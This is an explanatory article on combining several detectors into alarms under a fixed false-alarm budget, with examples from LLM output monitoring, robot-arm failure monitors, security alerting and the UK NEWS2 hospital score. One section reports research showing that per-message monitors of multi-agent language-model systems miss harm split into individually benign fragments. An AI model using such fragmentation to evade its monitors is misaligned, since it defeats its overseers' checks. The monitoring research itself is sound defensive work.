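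Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues studied a much simpler rule in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). A separate verifier model scores a language model's output at every step, and the system raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses a threshold. They calibrated the threshold on whole outputs, so the false-alarm rate is measured per output and already accounts for the repeated chances to alarm. They found this rule competitive with sequential tests, which analyse the whole history of scores.

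*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, compares the rule with a sequential test called e-valuator at a 20% false-alarm budget:

| Outputs | Single-score threshold | e-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions, Mistral-7B | about 80% | 80% |
| Maths solutions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 75% | 76% |
| FineHarm conversations | almost 99.5% | same |
| Anthropic Red Teaming conversations | 32% | 54% |

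The simple rule also tended to raise an alarm earlier. On the maths problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised one after about 40% of the solution on average, compared with 49% for e-valuator.

Both rules in this comparison combine one verifier's readings over time, so the result doesn't show that one detector is as good as several. Choosing between the rules is much like choosing between a maximum and a sum. A rule that alarms on any single step puts a threshold on the highest score so far, which suits a proof with one wrong step. The gap on the Red Teaming conversations may mean that no single reading stood out there. The verifier for those conversations was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, while for FineHarm it was a model the researchers had trained to detect harm.

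An operator who expects both sudden and gradual failures could run both rules on the same verifier, giving each half of the false-alarm budget. With 95% confidence in each stream, this would require 29 benign outputs for a total budget of 20% and 598 for a total budget of 1%.

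## Robot failure monitoring with two unsplit budgets

Giving each of two detectors half of the false-alarm budget keeps their combined false-alarm rate within the budget. Some monitors instead calibrate each detector as if it had the whole budget. Adding a detector then raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so comparing the pair with either detector alone mixes the two effects.

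Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built such a monitor for robot arms. They also counted which runs set off which detector, so readers can work out what each detector contributed.

### What each branch measures

The arm's controller is a *policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into short sequences of movements. ReAP monitors it with two branches, each giving a risk score between 0 and 1.

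- The *detector* scores the current camera images. Liu and colleagues trained it on runs labelled only as successes or failures. Its target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one, because the early part of a failed run usually looks normal.
- The *predictor* takes the current images and the movements that the policy has proposed. It estimates what the detector's internal representation will be after those movements, and the detector's final layer turns that estimate into a score.

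The predictor can therefore raise an alarm before anything looks wrong. In one run the gripper rotated too far while grasping, and only the predictor flagged it. The detector does better once the failure is visible, for example when an object has tipped over. But the two branches share a representation and a final layer, so an odd-looking scene in a successful run can easily set off both.

Scores vary during a run even when nothing is wrong, so the thresholds vary too. For each branch, Liu and colleagues calibrated them on successful runs in three steps:

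1. Use about 30% of the runs to calculate the average score μ and a measure of spread m at each point in a run.
2. For each remaining run, find the largest value that (score − μ)/m reaches at any point.
3. Let q be the (1 − α) quantile of those values, and set the threshold at μ + qm.

The alarm unit is a whole run because step 2 keeps only each run's highest value. Both branches use the same α, and the system alarms if either crosses its threshold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the total false-alarm rate could then reach 2α even if each branch's rate were at most α. They treat α as a sensitivity setting and measure the actual rate on separate runs.

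### What each branch adds

The most detailed counts cover two policies, OpenVLA and π0, with 150 runs each on a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO-10. These counts are for α = 0.15 and one of three random seeds.

| Branches that alarm | OpenVLA, 75 failed runs | OpenVLA, 75 successful runs | π0, 60 failed runs | π0, 90 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
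| Detector | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

On OpenVLA, the any-alarm rule had a false-alarm rate of 28%, close to the union bound of 30% for two branches with nominal rates of 15% each. The branches exceeded those rates, at 17% and 19%, and the total stayed under 30% only because six successful runs set off both.

Adding the detector to the predictor catches only 4 more failures and causes 8 more false alarms, although the detector by itself catches 45 failures with 14 false alarms. The predictor already catches most of those 45 failures, but most of the 14 false alarms are new. The 4 extra failures are weak evidence that the detector adds information. The predictor leaves 79 runs unflagged, including 17 failures, and the detector flags 12 of those 79 runs. Flagging 12 of them at random would catch at least 4 failures about 23% of the time.

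Adding the predictor to the detector gives a much better tradeoff, catching 17 more failures with 7 more false alarms. An operator who can use only one branch on OpenVLA should keep the predictor. On π0, both branches help. Adding the detector to the predictor catches 9 more failures with one more false alarm, and adding the predictor to the detector catches 4 more with one more. However, a single false alarm in 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the exact increase in false alarms is uncertain.

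These exchange rates also depend on how often the robot fails. Half of the OpenVLA runs in the table failed. If only 50 of 1,000 runs failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 3 more detections for about 100 more false alarms.

The type of failure can matter even more. Sentinel, an earlier any-alarm monitor from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), combines a check for erratic movement with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. On a box-closing task where the robot failed erratically, adding the video model raised detection from 99% to 100% and false alarms from 6% to 13%. On tasks where the robot mostly failed by moving steadily but doing the wrong thing, it raised detection from 44% to 93%, and false alarms again rose by about 7 points. The video model outputs only "ok"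 or "failure", so it has no threshold that an operator could tighten to fit a smaller share of the budget.

### The missing comparison at equal false alarms

A branch's extra detections justify its extra false alarms only if the operator couldn't get the same detections with fewer false alarms another way. The obvious alternative on OpenVLA is to drop the detector and lower the predictor's threshold until it flags 28% of successful runs, as the pair does. Liu and colleagues don't report results for this alternative. If the predictor's scores were normally distributed with equal spread for successful and failed runs, it would catch about 65 of the 75 failures at that rate, compared with 62 for the pair.

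That estimate rests on one seed. Apart from these counts, the main results are averages over three seeds and five values of α from 0.05 to 0.25, but the average rates can be recovered from the published metrics. On OpenVLA, the predictor alone detects 76% of failures with a 23% false-alarm rate, and the pair detects 81% with a 27% false-alarm rate. By the same normal approximation, the predictor alone would detect about 80% at a 27% false-alarm rate, so the two may well be equally good on OpenVLA.

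A fairer test would compare the pair at α = 0.10 with one branch at α = 0.20, since both have the same nominal total budget. The experiments included these settings, but Liu and colleagues average the results over the five values of α, which hides the comparison. They also don't compare the any-alarm rule with a single fused score at the same total false-alarm rate. Their results therefore can't show that two branches beat one within a fixed budget, or that separate alarms beat fusion.

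Joint calibration would be simple to add. Step 2 already reduces each successful run to one number per branch, so an operator could set a single q on the larger of the two. About 35 of the 50 successful runs for LIBERO-10 are used to set q. By Gao's formula, certifying a total false-alarm rate of 15% at 95% confidence takes 19 runs, while certifying 7.5% for each branch takes 39, so 35 runs are enough for the first but not the second.

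### The case for alarming on either branch

Liu and colleagues prefer the any-alarm rule mainly because it gives earlier warnings. Their main metric, time-weighted accuracy, averages the share of successful runs without an alarm and the mean credit for failed runs. A failed run earns 1 for an alarm at the very start and 0 for an alarm at the end or no alarm.

In all four combinations of policy and benchmark, the any-alarm rule had higher time-weighted accuracy than either branch alone, beating the better branch by 0.006 to 0.025. On OpenVLA, the average alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run instead of 41%, counting a missed failure as 100%. The any-alarm rule also beat the all-alarm rule on this metric in all four combinations.

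Earlier warning is a good reason to keep a branch that catches few additional failures, if stopping the robot sooner prevents damage. The detector can also run between the policy's decisions. It takes about 10 milliseconds per check, while the predictor takes about 81 milliseconds in total because it has to wait for the policy's proposed movements.

In the OpenVLA counts, though, the 8 extra false alarms outweigh any benefit from the 4 extra detections. To make up the difference, the detector would have to raise alarms about a tenth of a run earlier, on average, for the 41 failures that both branches catch. Part of any gain in speed comes from the larger budget, since lowering the predictor's threshold would also make its alarms earlier.

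### Requiring both detectors to agree

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, recommend the all-alarm rule instead. Their monitor, FIPER, alarms only when a novelty score and an uncertainty score exceed their thresholds at the same time. The novelty score is high when the camera images differ from those in successful runs, and the uncertainty score is high when repeated samples of the policy's next movements vary widely.

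The all-alarm rule doesn't require splitting the false-alarm budget, since its false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either detector. If each detector's rate is at most α, the guaranteed limit for the all-alarm rule is also α, compared with 2α for the any-alarm rule.

It is therefore hard to tell which rule is better by comparing them at the same α, but Römer and colleagues tested several kinds of threshold, and two of their results have similar detection rates. The all-alarm rule with a lenient threshold caught 91% of failures with a 35% false-alarm rate. The any-alarm rule with a stricter threshold caught 93% with a 57% false-alarm rate. The all-alarm rule thus raised over a third fewer false alarms, but its average alarm came later, at 30% of the maximum run length instead of 20%. Römer and colleagues suggest the any-alarm rule where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

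The false-alarm rates are high partly because many test runs used changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size, and the policy sometimes succeeded anyway. FIPER's detectors learn only from successful runs, so they respond to anything unusual, even when the run succeeds. Requiring uncertainty as well as novelty filters out many of these false alarms. ReAP's branches learn from failures, so an alarm from a single branch is more specific evidence of failure.

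This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. On OpenVLA, ReAP's all-alarm rule catches 41 failures at an 8% false-alarm rate, while the predictor alone would catch about 46 at that rate under the normal approximation. Requiring a text detector to agree with the probe likewise did not improve Raghav's agent monitor.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that includes Sentinel, still leaves better ways to combine its detectors to future work.

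### Two alarms out of four

Between the any-alarm and all-alarm rules lie rules that require k alarms out of n. Martinez (2026), in *VSCOUT*, uses one to remove outliers from an industrial process's historical data, so that engineers can set control limits on what remains. A neural network compresses each observation into a few numbers, and four indicators then look for different problems:

- a lasting shift in the process before this observation
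- a flag from at least one of several standard outlier detectors
- a large distance from the centre of the compressed data, measured by a statistic called Hotelling's T²
- a large error when the network reconstructs the observation

VSCOUT labels the observation an outlier if at least two indicators flag it. If each has a false-alarm rate p and they are independent, the total rate is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

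With p = 5%, this is 1.4%. Martinez uses the approximation 6p², with one p² for each of the six possible pairs, which gives 1.5%. Setting 6p² equal to a total of 5% allows a p of about 9% for each indicator, compared with 1.25% under an equal split with the any-alarm rule.

Correlation can quickly use up that allowance. Martinez notes that T² and the reconstruction error tend to rise together. If they always alarmed on the same benign observations, each at 5%, those two would satisfy the rule, and the total false-alarm rate would be 5.2% instead of 1.4%. Under any dependence, the total rate is at most the sum of the individual rates divided by k, because every system alarm requires at least k individual alarms. For two out of four at 5% each, that limit is 10%.

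In simulations without outliers, VSCOUT's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.9% to 5.3%, depending on the data. Overlapping evidence is probably one reason it exceeded 1.4%. The group of standard detectors includes another version of T², so one large distance can supply two of the required flags. The individual rates also weren't all 5%. The group of standard detectors flags an observation if any of its members does, which raises its false-alarm rate, and Martinez set the shift detector with a fixed penalty instead of a target rate.

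A k-of-n rule also makes a single strong reading much less useful. Suppose four independent detectors have standard normal benign scores and a total false-alarm budget of 1%:

| Rule | Attack raises one score by 3 | Attack raises two scores by 3 | Attack raises all four by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 58% | 82% | 33% |
| Two of four | 11% | 82% | 54% |
| All four | 3% | 10% | 51% |
| Sum of scores | 20% | 75% | 75% |

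The two-of-four rule matches the any-alarm rule when an attack moves two detectors and does better when it moves all four a little. When only one moves, detection falls from 58% to 11%, because the second alarm has to come by chance from one of the other three. Summing the scores catches more attacks than the two-of-four rule both when one detector moves and when all four do, since the sum also uses how far each score has moved.

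## Security alerts built from several weak signals

An attack on a company's computer network can leave only small traces. For example, someone signs in at an unusual hour, uses an unfamiliar device and later reads more data than usual. Each of these events also happens innocently every day, so a detector that raised an alarm for any one of them would soon use up its false-alarm budget. The case for a fused score is strongest when an attack produces only a weak signal in every detector.

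Security teams often combine weak signals through *risk-based alerting*. The system keeps a running risk score for each *entity*, such as a person, a device or a service, and an analyst reviews the entity only when its score crosses a threshold. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) groups scoring rules by whether they consider the severity of the triggered detection rules or the accumulation, variety, rarity and periodicity of an entity's alerts.

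*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several versions of this idea on simulated logs. The simulation has 200 people, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day, and Canale modelled it on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. It contains 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them.

### Noisy-OR and rarity weighting

The recommended version updates an entity's risk r, which starts at zero, as follows:

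1. A detection rule fires on the entity with a score s.
2. The system discounts the score by how often the rule fires. With f firings a day, the weight is w = s / (1 + f/10). This is *rarity weighting*.
3. The new risk is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). This is the *noisy-OR*.
4. Between signals, the risk halves every six hours.
5. The system alarms when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that two different signals contributed or that one has a weight of at least 0.5.

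If w were the probability that a signal came from an attack, and the signals were independent, the noisy-OR would give the probability that at least one signal came from an attack.

For example, three signals might arrive three hours apart, each with a score of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5, from rules that each fire twice a day. The first raises the risk to 0.5, which decays to 0.35 before the second raises it to 0.68. The risk then decays to 0.48, and the third signal raises it to 0.74, which sets off an alarm. If the rules fired 100 times a day instead, each weight would be 0.055, and an alarm would take 22 signals even if they all came at once.

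The noisy-OR is a sum on a logarithmic scale, because each signal adds −ln(1 − w) to −ln(1 − r). Small weights add up almost as in an ordinary sum, while a weight close to 1 can set off an alarm alone. When r starts at zero, a single signal needs a weight of at least 0.7 to do so. If scores run from 0 to 1, only a rule that fires about four times a day or less can produce such a weight. A rule that fires more often needs support from other signals, however high it scores a single event.

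Canale's plain noisy-OR also discounts frequent rules, but with the weight s / (1 + ln(1 + f)). The two formulas agree at about 36 firings a day. Above that rate, the recommended formula is much stricter. For a rule that fires 1,000 times a day with a score of 0.6, an alarm takes 16 signals under the plain version and about 200 under the recommended one. Below 36 firings a day, the recommended formula is more lenient. Under the plain version, the three rare signals in the example would reach a risk of at most 0.64, which is too low to raise an alarm.

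### Bundles of three faint anomalies

Canale tested whether fusion finds attacks that are faint in every detector. The test added ten bundles to each simulated run, each consisting of three faint anomalies on the same person or service, a few hours apart. Canale repeated the test with ten random seeds.

The comparison includes signatures, which match single events against known patterns, and correlation rules, which add lookup tables and counts over time. Behaviour baselines flag activity that is unusual for an entity, a sequence model flags events in an unusual order, and an Isolation Forest flags outliers in hourly activity. *Graph fusion* is a noisy-OR that also passes 40% of each signal's weight to linked entities, for example from a device to its owner.

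| Method | Bundles detected | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 25% | 4,640 |
| Isolation Forest | 42% | 270 |
| Correlation rules | 44% | 4,310 |
| Noisy-OR fusion | 66% | 290 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 70% | 30 |
| Sequence model | 79% | 14,000 |
| Behaviour baselines | 87% | 317 |
| Graph fusion | 88% | 688 |

The false-alarm counts come from the standard simulation, which has no bundles. The methods raise very different numbers of false alarms, so the detection rates do not compare them at equal budgets. Behaviour baselines detect more bundles than rarity-weighted fusion but raise ten times as many false alarms. The clearest result is that rarity-weighted fusion detects more bundles and raises fewer false alarms than signatures, correlation rules, the Isolation Forest and plain noisy-OR fusion.

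Within a budget of 10 false alarms a day, rarity-weighted fusion caught 37% of all attacks in the runs with bundles, and signatures caught none. The 37% covers both ordinary attacks and bundles, and Canale gives no equal-budget figure for bundles alone. In the standard simulation, where most attacks are less faint, rarity-weighted fusion caught 49% within the same budget and behaviour baselines caught 7%. The second comparison is fair because both methods had more than enough alarms to use the whole budget.

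### How much of the gain comes from fusion

Adding signals together was not enough to get these results. Canale combined the same signals in several ways in the standard simulation:

| Combination | Attacks detected | False alarms a day | Detected within 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Rarity-weighted noisy-OR | 62% | 30 | 49% |

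The sum does worst because harmless signals from rules that fire often add up. Giving those rules less weight matters more here than choosing between a sum and a noisy-OR.

The maximum is the closest method in this table to separate alarms. It looks much worse than rarity-weighted fusion, but it raised only 0.9 false alarms a day, less than a tenth of the budget. With a lower threshold it would probably have caught more attacks, though the table doesn't show how many.

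Fusion's lead also shrinks against well-maintained rules. Security teams usually write exceptions for people and machines that repeatedly set off a rule harmlessly. With these exceptions, correlation rules alone caught 52% of attacks within 10 false alarms a day, compared with 63% for rarity-weighted fusion and 71% for graph fusion using the same rules. These figures use the best threshold for each simulated world, which an operator couldn't know in advance. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three worlds and tested them on seven others, rarity-weighted fusion caught 61% with about 9 false alarms a day, and graph fusion caught 71% with about 11. The rules caught 43% but produced only 0.4 false alarms a day, because many of their alerts had the same score and the threshold had to keep or drop them together.

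The exceptions were written with knowledge of only 16 of the 26 attack types. On the other 10, detection fell to 22% for both the rules and rarity-weighted fusion, and to 30% for graph fusion.

Links between entities help most when an attack crosses several systems. With a budget of 10 false alarms a day, removing the links lowered detection of these attacks from 81% to 62%, but lowered detection of attacks within one system only from 66% to 63%. Giving the system a longer memory, by raising the half-life of the risk from 1 hour to 24, increased false alarms from about 10 to 120 a day and lowered detection within the budget from 56% to 33%. Harmless signals are much more common than signs of attack, so the extra time lets them build up more risk.

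The simulation favours fusion because every system keeps complete logs and the tables that link people to devices have no gaps. Canale also used CERT, a synthetic collection of insider-threat logs from another generator, with weaker results. Within a budget of 10 false alarms a day, behaviour baselines alone caught 53% of insiders there, while rarity-weighted fusion caught 30%. Fusion again used less than the full budget, with 0.9 false alarms a day.

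On real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, rarity-weighted fusion raised three alerts a day and found none of 169 cases of simulated intrusion by a security team. The baselines fired 32,000 times a day on these logs. A rule that fires that often gets a weight of at most 0.0003, and with only one kind of log, there were no other signals to add to it. The baselines by themselves found 37% of the cases, but none when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

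### A limit on separate alarms

Each event in the bundles contains weak evidence. Detection is harder when each part of a harmful action looks like ordinary activity and only the combination is harmful. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on what separate alarms can detect in this case. They study systems of several language-model agents in which a monitor checks each message or tool call by itself.

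Suppose a case consists of K fragments, each with its own alarm, and the system uses the any-alarm rule. Let αᵢ be the false-alarm rate for fragment i. Let dᵢ be the *total variation distance* between benign and harmful versions of that fragment, which is the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of any detector that sees only fragment i. It is 0 if the two versions have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Then

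detection rate ≤ (α₁ + … + α_K) + (d₁ + … + d_K)

Fragment i of a harmful case sets off its alarm with probability at most αᵢ + dᵢ, by the definition of dᵢ. The probability that at least one fragment sets off its alarm is therefore at most the sum of αᵢ + dᵢ over all fragments, by the union bound.

With three fragments, a total false-alarm budget of 1% and a distance of 2% for each fragment, the any-alarm rule can detect at most 1% + 3 × 2% = 7% of harmful cases. If the distances are zero, it can detect at most 1%, which is no better than flagging 1% of cases at random.

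Adding detectors or cutting fragments into smaller pieces doesn't get around this limit. If an operator splits the same budget among more detectors for the same fragment, the αᵢ still add up to the budget. Together, those detectors form a single rule based only on that fragment, so their combined detection rate still can't exceed their combined false-alarm rate by more than dᵢ. The same bound applies if each detector uses a smaller piece of the fragment, because their combined output still depends only on that fragment. An operator can raise detection by allowing more false alarms for each fragment, but when the distances are zero, the extra detections are no better than chance.

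In Hu and Wang's experiments, raising the false-alarm budget from 1% to 10% left the detection rate of a fragment-by-fragment monitor at 2% to 3% when the fragments looked benign individually.

### Why a joint score can do better

A joint score can exceed the limit because it can measure how fragments relate to each other. Suppose each case has two fragments, each a random number from 1 to 100. The two numbers are independent in benign cases and always match in harmful ones. Either number alone has the same distribution in both kinds of case, so both distances are zero, and separate alarms with a total false-alarm budget of 1% detect at most 1% of harmful cases. A detector that alarms whenever the numbers match also has a 1% false-alarm rate, but it catches every harmful case.

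The joint score has to measure the right relation between the signals. Adding two uninformative suspicion scores would only produce another uninformative score. In Hu and Wang's experiments, a monitor given all the fragments together in their original form caught none of 50 attacks. A monitor that could reconstruct the combined result caught all 50, but only because the researchers had given it the method for doing so.

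This example also relies on the fragments depending on each other. If the fragments are independent in both benign and harmful cases, replacing the i-th benign fragment with a harmful one changes the joint distribution by at most dᵢ. Replacing all K fragments one at a time therefore changes it by at most d₁ + … + d_K, so no joint score's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than that sum. When the sum is close to zero, a fused score, like separate alarms, has a detection rate barely above its false-alarm rate.

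When evidence is faint but real, as in Canale's bundles, the limit may not rule anything out. For the earlier detectors A and B, an attack that raises both scores by 1.5 has a distance of 55% for each detector. This puts the limit above 100%, even though separate alarms catch only 26% of these attacks.

A threshold on the sum outperforms separate alarms by much more when the evidence is spread over many readings. Suppose an attack raises each of 1,000 independent, normally distributed readings by a tenth of a standard deviation. With a total false-alarm budget of 1%, separate alarms catch about 1.5% of these attacks, while a threshold on the sum catches 80%.

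### Reserving part of the budget for a fused stream

An operator who expects both strong single readings and faint evidence across several detectors can run both designs at once. The fused score is then one more alarm stream with its own share of the false-alarm budget. The union bound still holds, even though the fused score depends heavily on the individual scores.

For A and B, suppose the sum gets half of the 1% budget and each detector gets a quarter. The system alarms if the sum exceeds 3.64 or either score exceeds 2.81. The same split works for ten detectors, with half of the budget for their sum and 0.05% for each. The table compares this mixed design with the earlier rules, all with a budget of 1%:

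| Rule | Two detectors, one raised by 3 | Two detectors, both raised by 1.5 | Ten detectors, one raised by 3 | Ten detectors, all raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 42% | 42% | 8% | 80% |
| Separate alarms | 67% | 26% | 47% | 17% |
| Mixed design | 61% | 35% | 41% | 73% |
| Fisher's method | 62% | 39% | 25% | 73% |

With two detectors, Fisher's method is slightly better than the mixed design on both attacks, partly because the sum and the single scores often raise the same false alarms. This overlap leaves the mixed design with a false-alarm rate of only about 0.85%, below its 1% budget. Joint calibration lowers the thresholds to 3.56 and 2.75 and raises detection to 63% and 38%, almost the same as Fisher's method.

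With ten detectors, the mixed design is the better compromise. For each kind of attack, it detects 6 or 7 percentage points fewer attacks than the best rule for that kind, whereas the wrong single rule detects 39 points fewer for one kind and 63 fewer for the other. Reserving half of the false-alarm budget for the sum of the scores makes the individual detectors only slightly less sensitive, since each one's threshold rises only from 3.09 to 3.29.

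Canale tested a related design that sends alerts from severe rules straight to analysts and fuses the behavioural signals. With rules that had exceptions, this design caught 56% of attacks within 10 false alarms a day, compared with 63% for fusing everything. The direct and fused alerts shared one budget of 10 false alarms a day, so this didn't test reserved shares.

A better illustration is Canale's test of a classifier that judges whether a new program is malicious. The simulated company installed 3,000 new harmless programs each working day, so the mere arrival of a new program meant little, and fusion without the classifier caught 4% of attacks that used a new malicious program. Canale then added the classifier either as one more signal in the fused score or as a separate stream:

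| Harmless programs | Classifier inside the fused score | Classifier as a separate stream |
|---|---|---|
| Built with familiar tools | 75% detected, 42 false alarms a day | 95% detected, 45 false alarms a day |
| Built with unfamiliar tools | 49% detected, 47 false alarms a day | 98% detected, 582 false alarms a day |

With familiar programs, rarity weighting discounted a classifier that was usually right. A separate stream recovered the lost detections and added about three false alarms a day. With unfamiliar programs, the same stream overwhelmed the analysts because it had a fixed threshold and no cap on its daily alarms. A cap would have protected the analysts, but many harmless programs scored as high as the malicious ones, so a stream limited to a few alarms a day would have missed many attacks.

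A noisy detector can do similar damage inside the fused score. In one simulated run, adding the sequence model to rarity-weighted fusion raised overall detection from 53% to 62%, but it also raised false alarms from 33 to 275 a day. With a limit of 10 false alarms a day, detection fell from 41% to 3%. Canale recommends giving the sequence model its own budget or requiring another detector to confirm its alarms. A separate budget would mainly protect the other detectors, since the sequence model alone caught only 4% of attacks within the same limit.

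## Hospital early warning scores with a single-measurement trigger

Most hospitals in the UK use a mixed design like this on their wards. Nurses score each of a patient's vital signs and add up the points. A high total prompts a review, and so does a single very abnormal sign, whatever the total. The total is a fused score, and the single-sign trigger adds a separate alarm stream for each sign.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 to replace various local scores, and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017.

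### Points, totals and responses

Each of six vital signs gets 0 to 3 points, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. The bands below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths a minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
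| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse (beats a minute) | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A second oxygen scale applies to patients whose doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92%, usually because of chronic lung disease. The College recommends these responses:

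| Trigger | Nurses repeat the measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| Total of 1 to 4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides what to do |
| A 3 in any one sign | At least hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| Total of 5 or 6 | At least hourly | Urgent assessment by staff trained in acute illness |
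| Total of 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, and possible transfer |

In the 2012 version, a score of 3 on a single measurement ranked equally with a total score of 5. The 2017 revision ranked that score one level lower and made new confusion worth 3 points. The College has since published implementation guidance (2020), and a NEWS2 observation chart (2022) keeps the same bands for oxygen saturation. In July 2026, the College's web page, *The National Early Warning Score*, still listed NEWS2 as the latest version.

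### Two patients

The two triggers catch different patients. The first patient below has one extreme sign, and the second has several mild abnormalities.

| Measurement | First patient | Points | Second patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths a minute | 16 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 105 | 1 |
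| Pulse | 38 | 3 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.6 | 0 | 38.4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** | | **6** |

The first patient's total of 3 would prompt only a nurse's assessment, but staff also call the medical team because the pulse is 38. The heart's electrical system may be failing, or the patient may be fit, with a naturally slow pulse. The second patient has no sign worth 3 points, so only the total prompts an urgent assessment. This pattern is common in serious infection, and the College advises staff to consider sepsis whenever a patient at risk of infection has a total of 5 or more. A patient can reach a total of 12 without scoring 3 on any sign.

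The total misses the first patient because no vital sign can add more than 3 points, so one sign can't reach 5 by itself, however extreme it is. An unresponsive patient whose other signs are normal has a total of 3. This differs from the sum of A and B, where the second detector's noise raised the threshold, because a normal vital sign adds zero points.

The single-sign trigger adds alarms only for patients breathing ordinary air. Patients on extra oxygen already have 2 points, so any sign worth 3 brings their total to at least 5, which is enough to raise an alarm without the trigger.

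### The evidence from Portsmouth

The rule that one vital sign scoring 3 points should prompt a review began as a consensus among the clinicians who designed NEWS. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, tested it on 942,887 observation sets (each one round of measurements on one patient) from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. The outcome was death, cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

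To stop long stays from dominating the risk estimates, the researchers picked one set at random from each stay and repeated this 10,000 times. They compared the odds of an adverse event with those at a total of 5:

| Total | Does any sign score 3? | Odds of an adverse event, relative to a total of 5 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Either | 1.00 | 0.79–1.22 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.54 | 0.32–0.79 |
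| 4 | No | 0.41 | 0.27–0.55 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.14–0.37 |
| 3 | No | 0.20 | 0.14–0.27 |

At the same total, patients with an extreme vital sign had slightly higher odds, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A change of one point in the total changed the odds more. The 2012 rule required a doctor to see patients with a total of 3 from one sign but not those with a total of 4 from several, although the second group seemed to be at higher risk.

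Jarvis and colleagues then calculated the workload if the hospital had applied each rule to every observation set. They counted an adverse event as detected if there was at least one escalation in the 24 hours before it. Escalating only at totals of 5 or more would have produced 220 escalations and detected 2.99 adverse events a day. Adding the single-sign trigger would have increased escalations by 40%, to 307 a day, and detected events by 3%, to 3.08 a day.

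The relevant measure is the trigger's marginal yield, as it is for the second branch of a robot monitor. The total score required about 74 escalations for each event it detected, whereas the single-sign trigger required nearly 1,000 for each event it added. These figures are approximate. The extra escalations should correspond to the 36,207 sets with a total of 3 or 4 and a sign worth 3 points, but over the study's stated 488 days those sets average 74 a day, not 87. At 74 a day, the trigger would still require over 800 escalations per added event.

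The analysis with one set per stay supports the same conclusion. The sets flagged only by the single-sign trigger made up 3.8% of all sets and 4.7% of those that preceded an adverse event. They were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely as an average set to precede one, while sets with totals of 5 or more were over nine times as likely.

Jarvis and colleagues also plotted the share of observation sets that would cause an escalation against the share of adverse events detected. The single-sign trigger increased the workload needed to detect the same number of events, so an operator who wanted a few more detections would do better to lower the threshold on the total score.

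### Reasons to keep the trigger anyway

The same results look better for the single-sign trigger when one counts missed events. The total alone missed 6.4% of adverse events, and adding the trigger reduced this to 3.7%, so the trigger caught about two fifths of the events that the total missed. Because the total already detects most events, any additional trigger will look as if it raises many alarms for each extra event it catches, compared with the total.

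The risk estimates for the trigger may also be too low. During the study, hospital policy required escalation only at total scores of 6 or more, but staff could call for help whenever they were worried. If they called more often about patients with one extreme sign, and treatment then prevented some adverse events, an extreme sign would look safer than it is. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge this but couldn't measure the effect. They add that a problem in one organ is often easier to identify and treat than several subtle ones.

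The 3-point band also covers a wide range, so pulses of 131 and 180 both score 3 points. Pulses near 131 are probably much more common, so they have the most influence on the band's average risk. A low average therefore doesn't show that a pulse of 180 is safe to ignore. Jarvis and colleagues agree that truly extreme values should lead to escalation and argue only that 3 points is too low a bar.

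The risk also varies between signs, though at most two stood out. A temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5, but it was rare. Reduced consciousness was much more common and may have been a better warning than most signs, although its risk was not significantly higher than with a total score of 5.

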